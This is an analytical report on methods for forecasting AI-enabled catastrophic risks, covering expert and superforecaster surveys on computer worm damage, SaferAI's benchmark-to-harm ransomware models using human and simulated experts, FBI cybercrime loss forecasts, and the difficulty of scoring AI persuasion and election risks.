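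They use three different ranges for D, however: $10 billion to $150 billion in the chapter on damage, $1 billion to $150 billion in the risk model that uses the survey answers, and $10 billion to $100 billion in a later calculation. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about $39 billion, $12 billion and $32 billion. The choice of range could therefore change a result about threefold, even if the survey answers stayed the same.

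### Asking for the risk directly

In the first wave of the survey, participants also estimated the risk without the model. They gave the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026. Separately, they assigned probabilities to ranges of total worm damage for the year. Halstead and Righetti multiplied each range's probability by its damage and added up the results. The table gives medians, with the baseline before the arrow and the AI scenario after it.

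| Estimate for 2026 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a $10 billion worm | about 12% → 41% | about 5% → 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms | $15 billion → $67 billion | $10 billion → $33 billion |

(The two baseline chances are inferred from the reported increases, 3.5 times for the experts and three times for the superforecasters.)

The experts' 12% is for damage of $10 billion, while the historical 13% is for worms that cost $1 billion, so the two can't be compared directly. NotPetya is the only worm that may have reached $10 billion, and one such worm in 17 years is a rate of about 6% a year. The superforecasters' baseline is close to that rate and the experts' is twice as high, but one event is too little evidence to show that either is wrong.

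Halstead and Righetti converted the baseline chances into expected damage from the first major worm, using their own range for its cost. The result was $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $990 million for the superforecasters, which Halstead and Righetti consider roughly consistent with history. The baselines from the bins were at least ten times the historical figure, and they call those baselines implausible.

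The top bin explains much of the excess. The median expert gave a 0.095% chance that worms would do between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of damage in 2026. Depending on the average damage within that range, this answer alone adds roughly $3 billion to $5 billion to the expected total. By comparison, the median expert's 20% chance of damage between $100 million and $1 billion adds at most $0.2 billion. To keep the top bin's contribution below $100 million, an expert would have to put its probability at about 0.003%. Few people have any feel for the difference between 0.1% and 0.003%, and many probably write 0.1% when they mean "almost certainly not".

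Halstead and Righetti reject the larger figures partly because the biggest worms should account for most of the harm, and past worms did far less damage than that. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a short record would usually understate the true average. If a trillion-dollar worm had a 0.1% chance of occurring each year, there would be a 98% chance of seeing none in 17 years. A better objection is that $1 trillion is more than five times the loss in the worst Lloyd's scenario. But respondents saw the totals their answers implied, could revise them, and confirmed the $15 billion and $10 billion figures, so these weren't just arithmetic mistakes.

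The answers agree much more closely on how much AI would multiply the risk. Both groups gave increases of between 3 and 4.5 times on both questions, although the dollar baselines differ more than tenfold between methods. The multiple therefore looks like the more reliable result, though people may be overreacting to a hypothetical question, as the biology panels may have done. The biology experts' fivefold increase is suspiciously similar, given how little computer worms and biological viruses have in common.

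Researchers could not make even this rough comparison with history for most cyber disasters. In a companion report summarised on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, Matthew van der Merwe estimates that a catastrophic attack on the US power grid would cause about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid so far.

### When AI might reach the threshold

The survey's respondents also estimated when AI would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to write elite exploits. In Halstead and Righetti's summary, the median is 2031 for the experts and 2029 for the superforecasters. The body of the report gives 2032 and 2030, from the first wave, and does not explain the difference.

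Both pairs of forecast dates now look too late. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Claude Mythos, which Anthropic previewed that April, did so 181 times. Halstead and Righetti therefore call the forecasts conservative. They do not think AI has met their condition, because Anthropic did not publicly release a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, and none of the demonstrated exploits had every feature of an elite one. But they find it hard to rule out that an unrestricted Mythos would meet it.

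Forecasters have made the same mistake elsewhere. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast was about right or fairly close on most tests, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. Some forecasters had not extended the existing trend, and some had expected companies to be reluctant to publish high scores.

As in biology, a model's own test results do not show how much it helps a moderately skilled person. But the gap between test results and the help a person gets is probably smaller in cyber, because a model that can write and test an exploit leaves much less for the hacker to do.

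The 41% and 15% forecasts for 2026 will probably never be scored, because they assume that anyone can download the model. Unless someone had released such a model, a year without a worm that causes $10 billion in damage would not be evidence against them. The forecasts also exclude worms that can rewrite themselves as they spread. Researchers have now built such a worm in an isolated test environment, according to Scientific American.

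### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

Losses from everyday cybercrime are much easier to check because the FBI publishes a total each year. In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, asked about future totals as well as global catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks. The last row of the table shows what the totals would be if reported losses kept growing by about 27% a year, as they did between 2022 and 2025.

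| Losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |
| Recent growth continues | $26 billion | $42 billion | $86 billion |

The experts expect losses in 2031 to be 52% higher with rapid AI progress than with slow progress, but even their rapid-progress forecast is well below the trend. They may be right to expect growth to slow, since few crimes can grow by 27% a year indefinitely. Still, individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament failed to beat a simple trend, so the trend in the last row is a credible alternative to the experts' forecast. The experts did allow for higher losses, giving a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in 2031 if AI progresses rapidly.

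The experts forecast $6 billion more in losses for 2026 in the rapid scenario, even though the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and more than a third of 2026 had passed when the survey opened. That difference seems large for the remaining months, although faster progress by 2030 might affect crime slightly in 2026. This may be another overreaction to a hypothetical question.

The FBI should publish its total for 2026 in the spring of 2027, but nobody will know until 2030 which scenario came true, and so which forecast to score. A total of $28 billion, for example, would fall halfway between the two forecasts. An additional forecast with no condition attached could be scored as soon as the total appeared. Good Judgment Open's *Will the total monetary value of victim losses* (2022) asked for a forecast of this kind, on whether the FBI's figure for 2022 would reach $9 billion. It reached $10.3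 billion, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026).

#### What the FBI counts

A good score on these questions would be little reason to trust someone's forecast of a computer worm. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) reports that fraud made up 85% of the $20.877 billion in losses for 2025. Investment scams cost $8.6 billion, and ransomware is not on the FBI's list of the ten costliest crimes. Many panellists expected deepfakes and personalised messages to increase losses, so they were largely forecasting how well AI deceives people, which is closer to persuasion than to breaking into computers.

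The total also depends on how many victims report the crime, and CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number never do. If more of them did, the total would rise even if crime did not. The FBI's first separate count of losses linked to AI was $893 million from 22,364 complaints, or about 4% of all reported losses. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) describes this count as a minimum. It is much less than the $6 billion gap between the experts' two forecasts for 2026.

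A major worm might barely affect the FBI's figures, since most victims could be companies abroad that wouldn't file complaints with it. The FBI's total for all cybercrime in 2020 was $4.2 billion, less than half of what NotPetya probably cost three years earlier. To score people who forecast worms, organisers could ask how many elite exploits investigators will discover in real attacks each year. Halstead and Righetti made a preliminary count with the help of an AI model, and found about four from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025 alone.

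## Models that turn benchmark scores into harm, with human and simulated experts

The worm survey asked people to suppose that AI had given hackers a particular skill. SaferAI, an organisation that works on measuring and managing AI risk, starts instead from a score that an AI system has already achieved on a hacking test. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn such a score into an estimate of damage. The aim is for developers to be able to say, for example, that they are 90% confident that expected damage will exceed $1 billion a year if a model scores above a certain level. A regulator could compare that figure with a limit, as in aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

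### The six steps

1. **Define scenarios.** The modellers choose combinations of attacker, target and method of attack.
2. **Split each scenario into factors.** These are the number of attackers, how often each one tries, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a success does.
3. **Set a baseline.** The modellers estimate each factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
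4. **Choose benchmarks.** They pair each factor with the test that seems most relevant to it.
5. **Map results to factors.** Experts estimate what each factor would be if attackers had an AI able to solve a given benchmark task.
6. **Combine the factors.** In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each factor from the experts' ranges, multiplies them, and repeats this many thousands of times.

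Each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert. An expert who is pessimistic about everything therefore produces some very high totals, which would be rarer if each run combined answers from different experts.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It divided each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. An attacker must complete every step, so the chance of a successful attack is the product of the chances of completing each step.

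### From a benchmark task to a damage figure

The paper gives the most detail on a ransomware model. In it, a gang of about ten people with about $1 million to spend attacks firms with 75 to 250 employees. The gang steals a firm's data, encrypts the firm's copy and demands a ransom. It gets into the network (a step called initial access) by exploiting a flaw in the firm's internet-facing software.

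For initial access, the modellers put the baseline chance of success at 60%, with a range of 25% to 90%. They paired this step with BountyBench, a test built from real software flaws that had earned bounties for the people who found them. BountyBench does not rank its tasks by difficulty, so the modellers used a language model to help rank 47 of them.

The best AI agent for which they had results had found five of the flaws, ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from the easiest. To convert this into a single level of ability, the modellers added the five ranks, which gave 113. They then added up ranks from the easiest task until one more would have passed that total:

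1 + 2 + 3 + … + 14 = 105

They therefore treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks, although it had solved only two of them. The experts were estimating the effect of an AI with a different mix of abilities from the agent that was tested.

Murray and colleagues simulated the experts in this example by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, to answer as five different security specialists. The most likely value for the chance of initial access rose to 66% for an AI at the agent's level and to 77% for one that could solve the hardest task. If nothing else changed, expected damage would rise from $102 million a year to about $113 million and $131 million respectively.

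The simulated experts also predicted that AI would help with other factors. The table gives each factor's most likely value, and the bottom row is the product of the rows above it.

| Factor | No AI | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves the hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Initial access | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
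| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the data | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Four other steps together | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| Damage per successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |
| Expected damage each year | $102 million | about $240 million | about $560 million |

(The modellers did not ask for new estimates of the four other steps, because each was already at least 85% likely to succeed.)

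In the paper's simulation, the most likely total damage with the AI of late 2025 is $103 million a year, with a 90% range from $9 million to $1.7 billion. This figure is not comparable with the $102 million baseline, because the baseline is a product of most likely values, while the $103 million is the most common result of a simulation with very lopsided ranges. Multiplying most likely values in both cases, as the table does, suggests that AI more than doubles the damage.

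Much of the uncertainty was already in the baseline, before the model accounted for AI. To estimate the number of gangs, the modellers started with about 700 affiliates, the individuals and gangs that rent ransomware from its developers. They then guessed what share were ten-person gangs, what share of those attacked firms of this size, and so on. This left about ten gangs, with a range of one to 40.

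The modellers estimated a gang's yearly attempts at 150 from its working hours, 350 from known successes, and 400 from the income needed to keep it together. The last two estimates assume that 10% of attempts succeed technically, but the probabilities for the model's steps multiply to 6.4%. At that rate, the two estimates would be about 550 and 625. The modellers chose 200, so using the highest figure instead could roughly triple the total.

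They made one check against real-world data. If every affiliate earned as much per person as the gangs in the model, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. The analysis firm Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The comparison is mildly reassuring about the baseline, but it does not test the estimates of what AI adds.

### What the nine models found

The nine scenarios range from an amateur who sends fake invoices to a leading state that steals weapons designs. In seven of them, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected damage. The increase was largest for the amateur's invoice fraud, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personalised emails. Better AI raised the expected damage further, but in the models it did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones.

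In the other two scenarios, espionage by a leading state and ransomware attacks on large companies, the AI of late 2025 lowered the expected damage. The simulated experts argued that its mistakes would slow down skilled attackers. Part of the fall is a statistical accident, though. The modellers represented quantities with a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

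Suppose the baseline for some quantity runs from 1 to 40, with 10 most likely and an average of 13.5. If a simulated expert thinks AI makes no difference but gives a narrower range, from 5 to 15, the average falls to 10. The model then shows a 26% drop that the expert didn't predict. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

None of the four main factors explained most of the increase across the models, and the number of attempts was never the largest contributor. According to the paper's summary, AI helps most with three steps of an attack, namely initial access, running malicious code and the final damaging act. The body of the paper adds gaining higher privileges and spreading through the network. That makes five of the 14 steps in the catalogue, so the finding is not very specific.

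Two pairs of models tested whether AI would let attackers take on bigger targets. The ransomware pair showed no clear sign of this. In the pair on power grid sabotage, AI drew more attackers towards large utilities, but successful attacks rose less against large utilities than against small ones.

### The human panels

SaferAI first tried the mapping on a single factor, in a pilot study published in March 2025. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the study's design. Two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated, for each of five AI systems, the chance that an attacker using it would succeed in developing malware. The chance without AI was 25%. The only information the experts had about each system was the hardest task it could solve on Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from professional competitions.

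Both panels gave higher figures for harder tasks, but the choice of panel alone changed the figures by an average of 16.6 percentage points, which is large compared with the starting point of 25%.

For the full ransomware model, SaferAI approached 43 experts and nine agreed to take part. The nine followed the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading the discussion between the two rounds. In each round, every expert gave 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of AI ability, each with a range and a written reason. SaferAI did not repeat this exercise for the other eight models.

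The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI became more capable. A probability cannot exceed 100%, so experts who start from 60% or 70% cannot differ much in how far they raise their estimates, whereas the number of gangs has no such limit.

The experts disagreed partly about what keeps criminals out of the ransomware business. Several thought the main barrier was getting accepted by an established group, which AI can't do much about. One such group had asked for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought new gangs could instead use old ransomware code that anyone can download. The experts broadly agreed that an AI able to solve only the easier tasks would hardly help with initial access, while one able to solve the harder tasks could bring the success rate close to 100%.

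They found ransom negotiation especially hard to judge from a hacking score. SaferAI had paired it with Cybench because some Cybench puzzles involve encryption, but encryption has very little to do with persuading a company to pay. A biological or persuasion model would probably have more factors that are hard to judge from a benchmark score.

Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert gave a value one-third of the baseline, and another gave the same estimate for every level of AI. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts.

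### Whether to split a harm into parts

Murray and colleagues argue that publishing an estimate for every factor lets experts see which ones they disagree on. Narrow questions are also easier to think about and make it more likely that experts have the same scenario in mind. If one person says ransomware will cost $50 million a year and another says $5 billion, they may be picturing different gangs and victims. A single total is also little help to a company that wants to know which step of an attack to defend.

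The alternative is to show experts everything known about a new AI system and ask them directly how much damage it will do. The argument for this is that the narrow questions may omit what matters most. If AI made ransomware more profitable, more criminals would use it, firms would spend more on defence, and gangs would run short of easy victims. Any of these effects could change the total damage more than a shift of a few percentage points in the estimate for initial access would. Experts asked for the total can take these effects into account. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not include defenders' reactions.

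Experts' agreement on each factor can also be misleading. If they still disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the factors combine. The published figure then reflects only the modellers' view of how to combine them.

However, people who give a total have to make all these adjustments in their heads, and nobody can check whether they did. The worm survey suggests they may make them badly, since respondents' direct estimates of worm damage were far above anything in the historical record.

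Errors can compound when a model multiplies its estimates. If a model has four factors and experts estimate each at double its true value, the product is 16 times too high. If the errors are independent, some will cancel out, and the typical error in the product is about fourfold. But experts who overrate AI on one factor will probably overrate it on the others, so the errors are unlikely to be independent.

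The factors themselves can be correlated too. Suppose an attack has nine steps. Half of all firms have weak security, and an attacker has a 90% chance at each step. The other half have strong security, and the chance is 30%. Averaged over all firms, the chance at each step is 60%, and multiplying nine of those gives

0.6⁹ ≈ 1%

The true success rate is

(0.9⁹ + 0.3⁹) / 2 ≈ 19%

SaferAI tries to avoid this by asking for the chance of each step given that the previous one succeeded. A firm that failed to stop one step is probably weak, so experts who follow the instruction will give a higher figure for the next. An expert who forgets and pictures an average firm every time will greatly underestimate the risk.

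That instruction covers only the steps of an attack, so it does not link the number of gangs to the size of the ransoms, although larger ransoms should attract more gangs. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, write that assuming independence is "rarely justified". Modelling the links is hard because each pair of factors would need its own estimate, and the number of pairs grows from ten with five factors to 45 with ten.

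Organisers could sensibly ask experts for both the parts and the total. If the two roughly agree, the model probably includes everything the experts consider important. If they differ tenfold, either the model or the experts' intuition is badly wrong, and the organisers can ask the experts to explain the difference.

### Language models as experts

SaferAI used simulated experts because nine models require thousands of estimates, and a human study of just one model takes weeks or months. Murray and colleagues tested the simulated experts by giving them the same ransomware questions as the human panel.

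The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. The differences in quantities matter more because the model multiplies several quantities together. If the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the damage per attack are each half the human figure, the total is an eighth of it. The human panel expected much larger increases in damage, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The humans may have been wrong, but their agreement with the simulated experts on probabilities is weak evidence that the totals agree.

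The simulated experts also sometimes made the mistake of expecting less help from an AI that could solve a harder task, although their instructions said it could solve all the easier ones as well. In the table above, the drop from 61% to 60% for running malicious code may be an example.

#### Scalable Delphi

Lorenz and Fritz tested the idea more thoroughly by running Delphi studies with five simulated experts and another language model as the facilitator. Fritz also co-wrote SaferAI's cyber paper, so the two projects are not fully independent.

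They first tested the simulated experts on quantities with known answers. They showed the experts several AI agents' scores on a hacking benchmark, hid one score, and asked for an estimate of it. Estimates from the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores on three benchmarks. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

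The correlations fell sharply when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, which shows that the simulated experts' predictions relied on prior information about the agents. The predicted ranges were too narrow, since only 39% to 80% contained the true score, depending on the benchmark.

These results are good, but the test only measured how well one benchmark score can be predicted from others. SaferAI needs experts to judge what a score means for crime, which is a much bigger inference.

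For that step, Lorenz and Fritz could only compare simulated experts with human ones. On the questions from the 2025 pilot, GPT-5.1 differed from the first human panel by 5.0 percentage points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. Claude Opus 4.1 differed from the first panel by 12.8 points and usually gave higher estimates.

The largest disagreement was over a puzzle called Unbreakable. The human experts estimated that an AI able to solve it would give attackers a 30% to 39% chance of success, while the simulated experts' estimates were 51% to 61%. The human experts had noticed that the puzzle was easier than its long solving time in competition suggested. The simulated experts may have treated the solving time as an accurate measure of difficulty.

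On SaferAI's ransomware questions, both models first gave ransom figures below the baseline. Lorenz and Fritz read the models' reasoning and found that most of the simulated experts had misread an ambiguous instruction. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay a ransom, of about $550,000 each. The question concerned the $550,000, but most of the simulated experts had started from $165,000, the average over all victims. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1 came within 6% of the human median. Being able to find and fix such a mistake within hours is an advantage over a human panel. But Lorenz and Fritz could see from the human answers that something was wrong, and researchers running a new study without a human panel would have no such comparison.

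They also repeated a well-known survey of experts on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. For 2050, in the scenario with more warming, both models predicted about 65 millimetres, while the human median was 120. For 2300, in the same scenario, the two models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The models' predictions differed from the survey's results even though the survey was old enough that the models could have seen those results in training.

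#### Forecasts that can be scored

Researchers can score language models directly on questions that resolve soon. Lorenz and Fritz cite two studies from 2024 in which the models forecast nearly as accurately as human crowds. One let the models search for information, and the other combined the forecasts of several models.

This is some reason to include AI systems on a panel, but as with superforecasters, it is unclear whether the skill carries over to rare catastrophes.

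### One simulated panel for every kind of harm

A language model can answer questions about biology, cyber and persuasion under the same instructions, so organisers could use one simulated panel for every domain. This would remove the worry that virologists and security specialists use probabilities differently. Organisers could also ask each question in twenty different wordings to see how much the answers change, which is more repetition than any human panel would accept.

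The panel's members would differ much less than their job descriptions suggest. On the ransomware questions, Lorenz and Fritz found that estimates from different personas on the same language model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points, while estimates from the same persona on different models differed by 4.8 points. After the simulated experts had seen each other's reasons, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore closer to one expert than to five, and their agreement after discussion is almost no evidence that they are right.

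If a panel overestimated every risk threefold, the ratios between its estimates would be unaffected. But the biases found so far depend on the kind of question, so they can distort comparisons between risks. SaferAI's simulated experts matched the humans on probabilities but gave much lower figures for quantities. If they halved every quantity, a cyber model that multiplies three quantities would produce an eighth of the human figure, while a biological model with only one would produce half. The biological risk would then look four times larger relative to the cyber risk than it does on the human figures, even though the same panel had judged both.

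Organisers can't correct for this with a fixed adjustment either, because the direction of the bias varies. In SaferAI's work, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave lower estimates of quantities than the human panel did. Lorenz and Fritz found that, for the more capable AI systems, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases in the numbers of gangs and attempts than the same panel did. Training may also affect estimates in some domains more than others. For example, training a model to be cautious about biological weapons may unintentionally change its estimates of how dangerous they are.

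A simulated panel would be more useful for comparisons if organisers built it from several developers' models and reported each model's answers separately. They could also score every model on seed questions from each domain to see whether its errors differ between domains.

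## Persuasion risk: few estimates and no agreed outcome

Researchers have published hardly any probabilities for a catastrophe caused by AI persuasion. The first difficulty is wording the question, because there is no agreed outcome to ask about. Biologists and security specialists disagree about probabilities, but they can usually agree on what would count as a disaster, and they can measure it in deaths from an epidemic or financial losses from a computer worm. Successful persuasion changes people's opinions, which they may or may not act on months later.

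### Trying to write the question

An organiser might begin with the harm threshold in the California and New York laws, and ask:

> Will AI persuasion cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident by the end of 2030?

Suppose that in 2028 an AI system spreads a false rumour that a minority group has poisoned a town's water, and a mob kills 60 people. Even with a known death toll, it would be unclear what caused the deaths, because the members of the mob chose to kill, a local politician may have repeated the rumour, and people in the town may have told similar stories for years. Investigators can't trace these decisions the way they can trace a worm back through computers that had no choice about running it.

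The organiser could loosen the wording to require only that AI "materially contribute" to the deaths. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets AI laws in California and the European Union, uses that phrase for harm on about this scale. But by 2030 AI-written posts will probably be circulating before almost any riot, so someone could always argue for a "yes". A stricter test would require that the deaths would not have happened without the AI, but nobody could establish that. Forecasters would end up guessing how the organiser planned to apply the test.

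The threshold also excludes much of what people fear, since an election can be stolen without anyone dying. Fraud is the only kind of persuasion whose harm has a dollar figure, but the FBI's total for investment scams combines a great many separate thefts, and the question is about a single incident.

A second version might deal with elections directly:

> Will AI persuasion change the winner of a national election in a G20 country by the end of 2030?

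Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election shows how hard it is to tell whether an AI campaign changed a result. Two days before the vote, a fake audio clip suggesting that the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud spread widely, and the pro-Russian candidate won. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian sentiment probably explain both the clip's popularity and the result. Nobody can rerun the vote without the clip to check. It would be even harder to tell in an election decided by a few thousand votes, because the weather, a televised debate and an AI campaign may each have changed the winner.

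Opinion polls might show when voters' views shifted, but not why, and they are vulnerable to fake responses. The political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 checks designed to catch automated survey responses, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*.

The organiser could ask whether an official inquiry will conclude that AI persuasion changed an election result. That question can be resolved, but the answers would largely be forecasts about inquiries. A government that won by manipulation is unlikely to investigate it, and a party that lost has a motive to allege it. A low probability could also reflect opposite views of the danger, because a panel might think that AI persuasion is weak or that successful persuasion would never come to light.

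Even with a perfect referee, people could disagree about how bad an outcome was. People of every party would call an epidemic a disaster, but an election winner's supporters will usually welcome the result. An expert's politics could therefore affect an estimate of persuasion risk in a way they wouldn't affect an estimate of damage from a computer worm.

### Asking about democracy instead

An organiser can avoid having to establish cause by asking only about the state of democracy. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its May and June 2026 survey of AI experts and superforecasters, which also asked about cybercrime losses. It used the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) Democracy Index, which scores countries from 0 to 10 and classes those at 4 or below as authoritarian. Two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, are now in that class.

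The median expert expected the number to stay at about two through 2040. But assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that two of the other eight (the US, Germany, Japan, the UK, India, France, Italy and Canada) will have joined them by 2040, and a 5% chance that the total will reach five or more.

The first answer is a best guess at a number and the second is the chance of an unusually high number, so they don't show risk rising from nothing to 25%. If the experts would have put the chance of four or more authoritarian states at 15% without any assumption about AI, assuming rapid progress would add only ten percentage points.

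The forecast is also not about persuasion. The experts who expected more authoritarian states argued that AI would strengthen surveillance, censorship and repression, which mostly control people without having to convince them. The measure would also miss much successful persuasion, because it counts a country only once the index classes it as authoritarian. AI could swing several elections in a country that remained a democracy on the index, and even a fall from flawed democracy to the "hybrid" class below it wouldn't count.

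The choice of index matters too. Democracy Without Borders reports that the EIU's latest edition found democracy stabilising worldwide, while Freedom House recorded a twentieth consecutive year of decline in freedom and the V-Dem project put democracy back at about its 1978 level. Two organisers could ask about "democratic backsliding", use different indexes, and resolve the same forecast in opposite ways. This question will at least resolve, unlike the best-known forecast about AI persuasion.

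### The rating that disappeared

In December 2023 OpenAI began rating its models' persuasive ability as low, medium, high or critical. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defined a medium model as about as persuasive as a newspaper opinion piece or a conversation with a randomly chosen person. A high model matched "a country-wide change agent", and a critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI did not say who counts as a country-wide change agent. In 2026 AI out-persuaded a group of debaters that included four world champions, but it is still unclear whether that would have met the standard for a high rating.

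A survey by the AI Digest, open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, asked whether OpenAI would report a model with a high persuasion rating by the end of 2025. The median answer was 40%, according to Epoch AI. The same question on the forecasting site Metaculus (*Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*) stood at 15%. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts as news comes in, so the two groups may have had different information.

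Neither figure can be scored, because OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. The survey's organisers explain in *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* that they also expected to void the question on biological and other weapons, since OpenAI had redefined that category. Epoch AI later resolved that question as a "yes". OpenAI still had a weapons threshold that resembled the old one, but it had no such threshold for persuasion.

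The new rules, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), define severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible route from the AI to the harm.
- Tests can closely track the potential for harm.
- The harm would be severe.
- Nobody could do the same thing with the tools of about 2021.
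- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

According to the framework, persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria", but it does not list the ones they fail. The second criterion looks difficult to meet, for the reasons above. The last does too, because voters can usually remove a government they were tricked into electing, as long as it still holds elections.

Fortune (2025) quoted a critic who called the change a mistake because language models were becoming so persuasive. It also quoted an AI safety researcher outside OpenAI who thought the change reasonable, because persuasion is hard to test before release and is a less clearly defined danger than weapons. The researcher is right that persuasion is hard to test, but the risk may still be large.

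European rules have since brought the subject back. OpenAI's governance framework lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks, but the company estimates the probability and severity of harm only for the other three. It describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and leaves the risk levels undefined. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a manipulation threshold in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says a model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings, with "additional expected harm at severe scale". The definition does not quantify that harm in people, votes or dollars.

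### What panels on disinformation have produced

The EU-funded ATHENA project ran a "mini-Delphi" with 27 European experts on foreign information manipulation. According to ADAPT Centre's *Experts Warn of “Disinformation Explosion” Fueled by AI, ATHENA Project Finds* (2025), they predicted that such manipulation would grow exponentially within three to five years. They warned that it could destabilise democracies, undermine scientific consensus, incite violence, harass minorities and manipulate financial markets.

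This prediction seems hard to score because it includes no growth rate or starting quantity. If "exponentially" means doubling every year, there will be 8 to 32 times as much manipulation at the end of the period. The prediction is also about the volume of manipulation, which could rise enormously without changing many minds. The harms are listed as things that could happen, without probabilities.

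*Expert Foresight on AI-Driven Disinformation*, an article on the project's findings, acknowledges that AI-generated disinformation had less impact in 2024 than people had anticipated, but reports that experts still expect a substantial rise. The experts may have had good reasons to think the next few years would be different. Without numerical forecasts from before and after 2024, though, nobody can tell whether that year's smaller impact changed their minds.

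Other panels have answered different questions. In *Structured expert elicitation on disinformation, misinformation, and malign influence*, experts used a modified Delphi procedure to rank ways of fighting disinformation and the barriers to doing so. In *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation* (2026), election interference by deepfake video ranked highest among the urgent risks, at 78%. That figure is a rating of urgency, not a probability, so it cannot be compared with a 1.5% chance of an epidemic. A larger panel of 272 experts rated false information, but its ratings are not probabilities either.

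Specialists also disagree about which kinds of persuasion are riskiest. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports a pilot by the research organisation FAR.AI in which eight researchers ranked persuasion scenarios by risk. For nearly every scenario, at least one researcher chose each rank, from most to least risky.

### Predictions about the 2024 elections

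Nearly half the world's population could vote in the elections of 2023 and 2024, and many people predicted that AI would disrupt them. In a review published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in July 2025, Simon and Altay quote warnings of a "tech-enabled Armageddon" and of elections getting "screwed up", and compare the warnings with what researchers and fact-checkers found.

| Place or platform | AI-generated material found |
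|---|---|
| UK general election | 16 confirmed viral cases |
| EU and French elections | 11 viral cases in total |
| India | fewer than 24 of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages |
| Bangladesh | 1.9% of fact-checked content (deepfakes only) |
| United States | about 6% of the misinformation examples one project tracked |
| Meta's platforms, worldwide | under 1% of fact-checked misinformation |

Much of the AI material was satire, translation or openly artificial campaign art. Politicians and influencers spread many false claims without using AI. In one expert working group, every participant admitted they had expected AI to play a bigger part in 2024 than it did.

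The alarming predictions clearly failed, but no one can be scored for calibration on them because "Armageddon" is not a probability. The outcome doesn't show that someone who privately thought there was a 10% chance of serious disruption was wrong. Simon and Altay had also argued in 2023 that people were exaggerating the danger, so they had already taken a side in the debate they are assessing.

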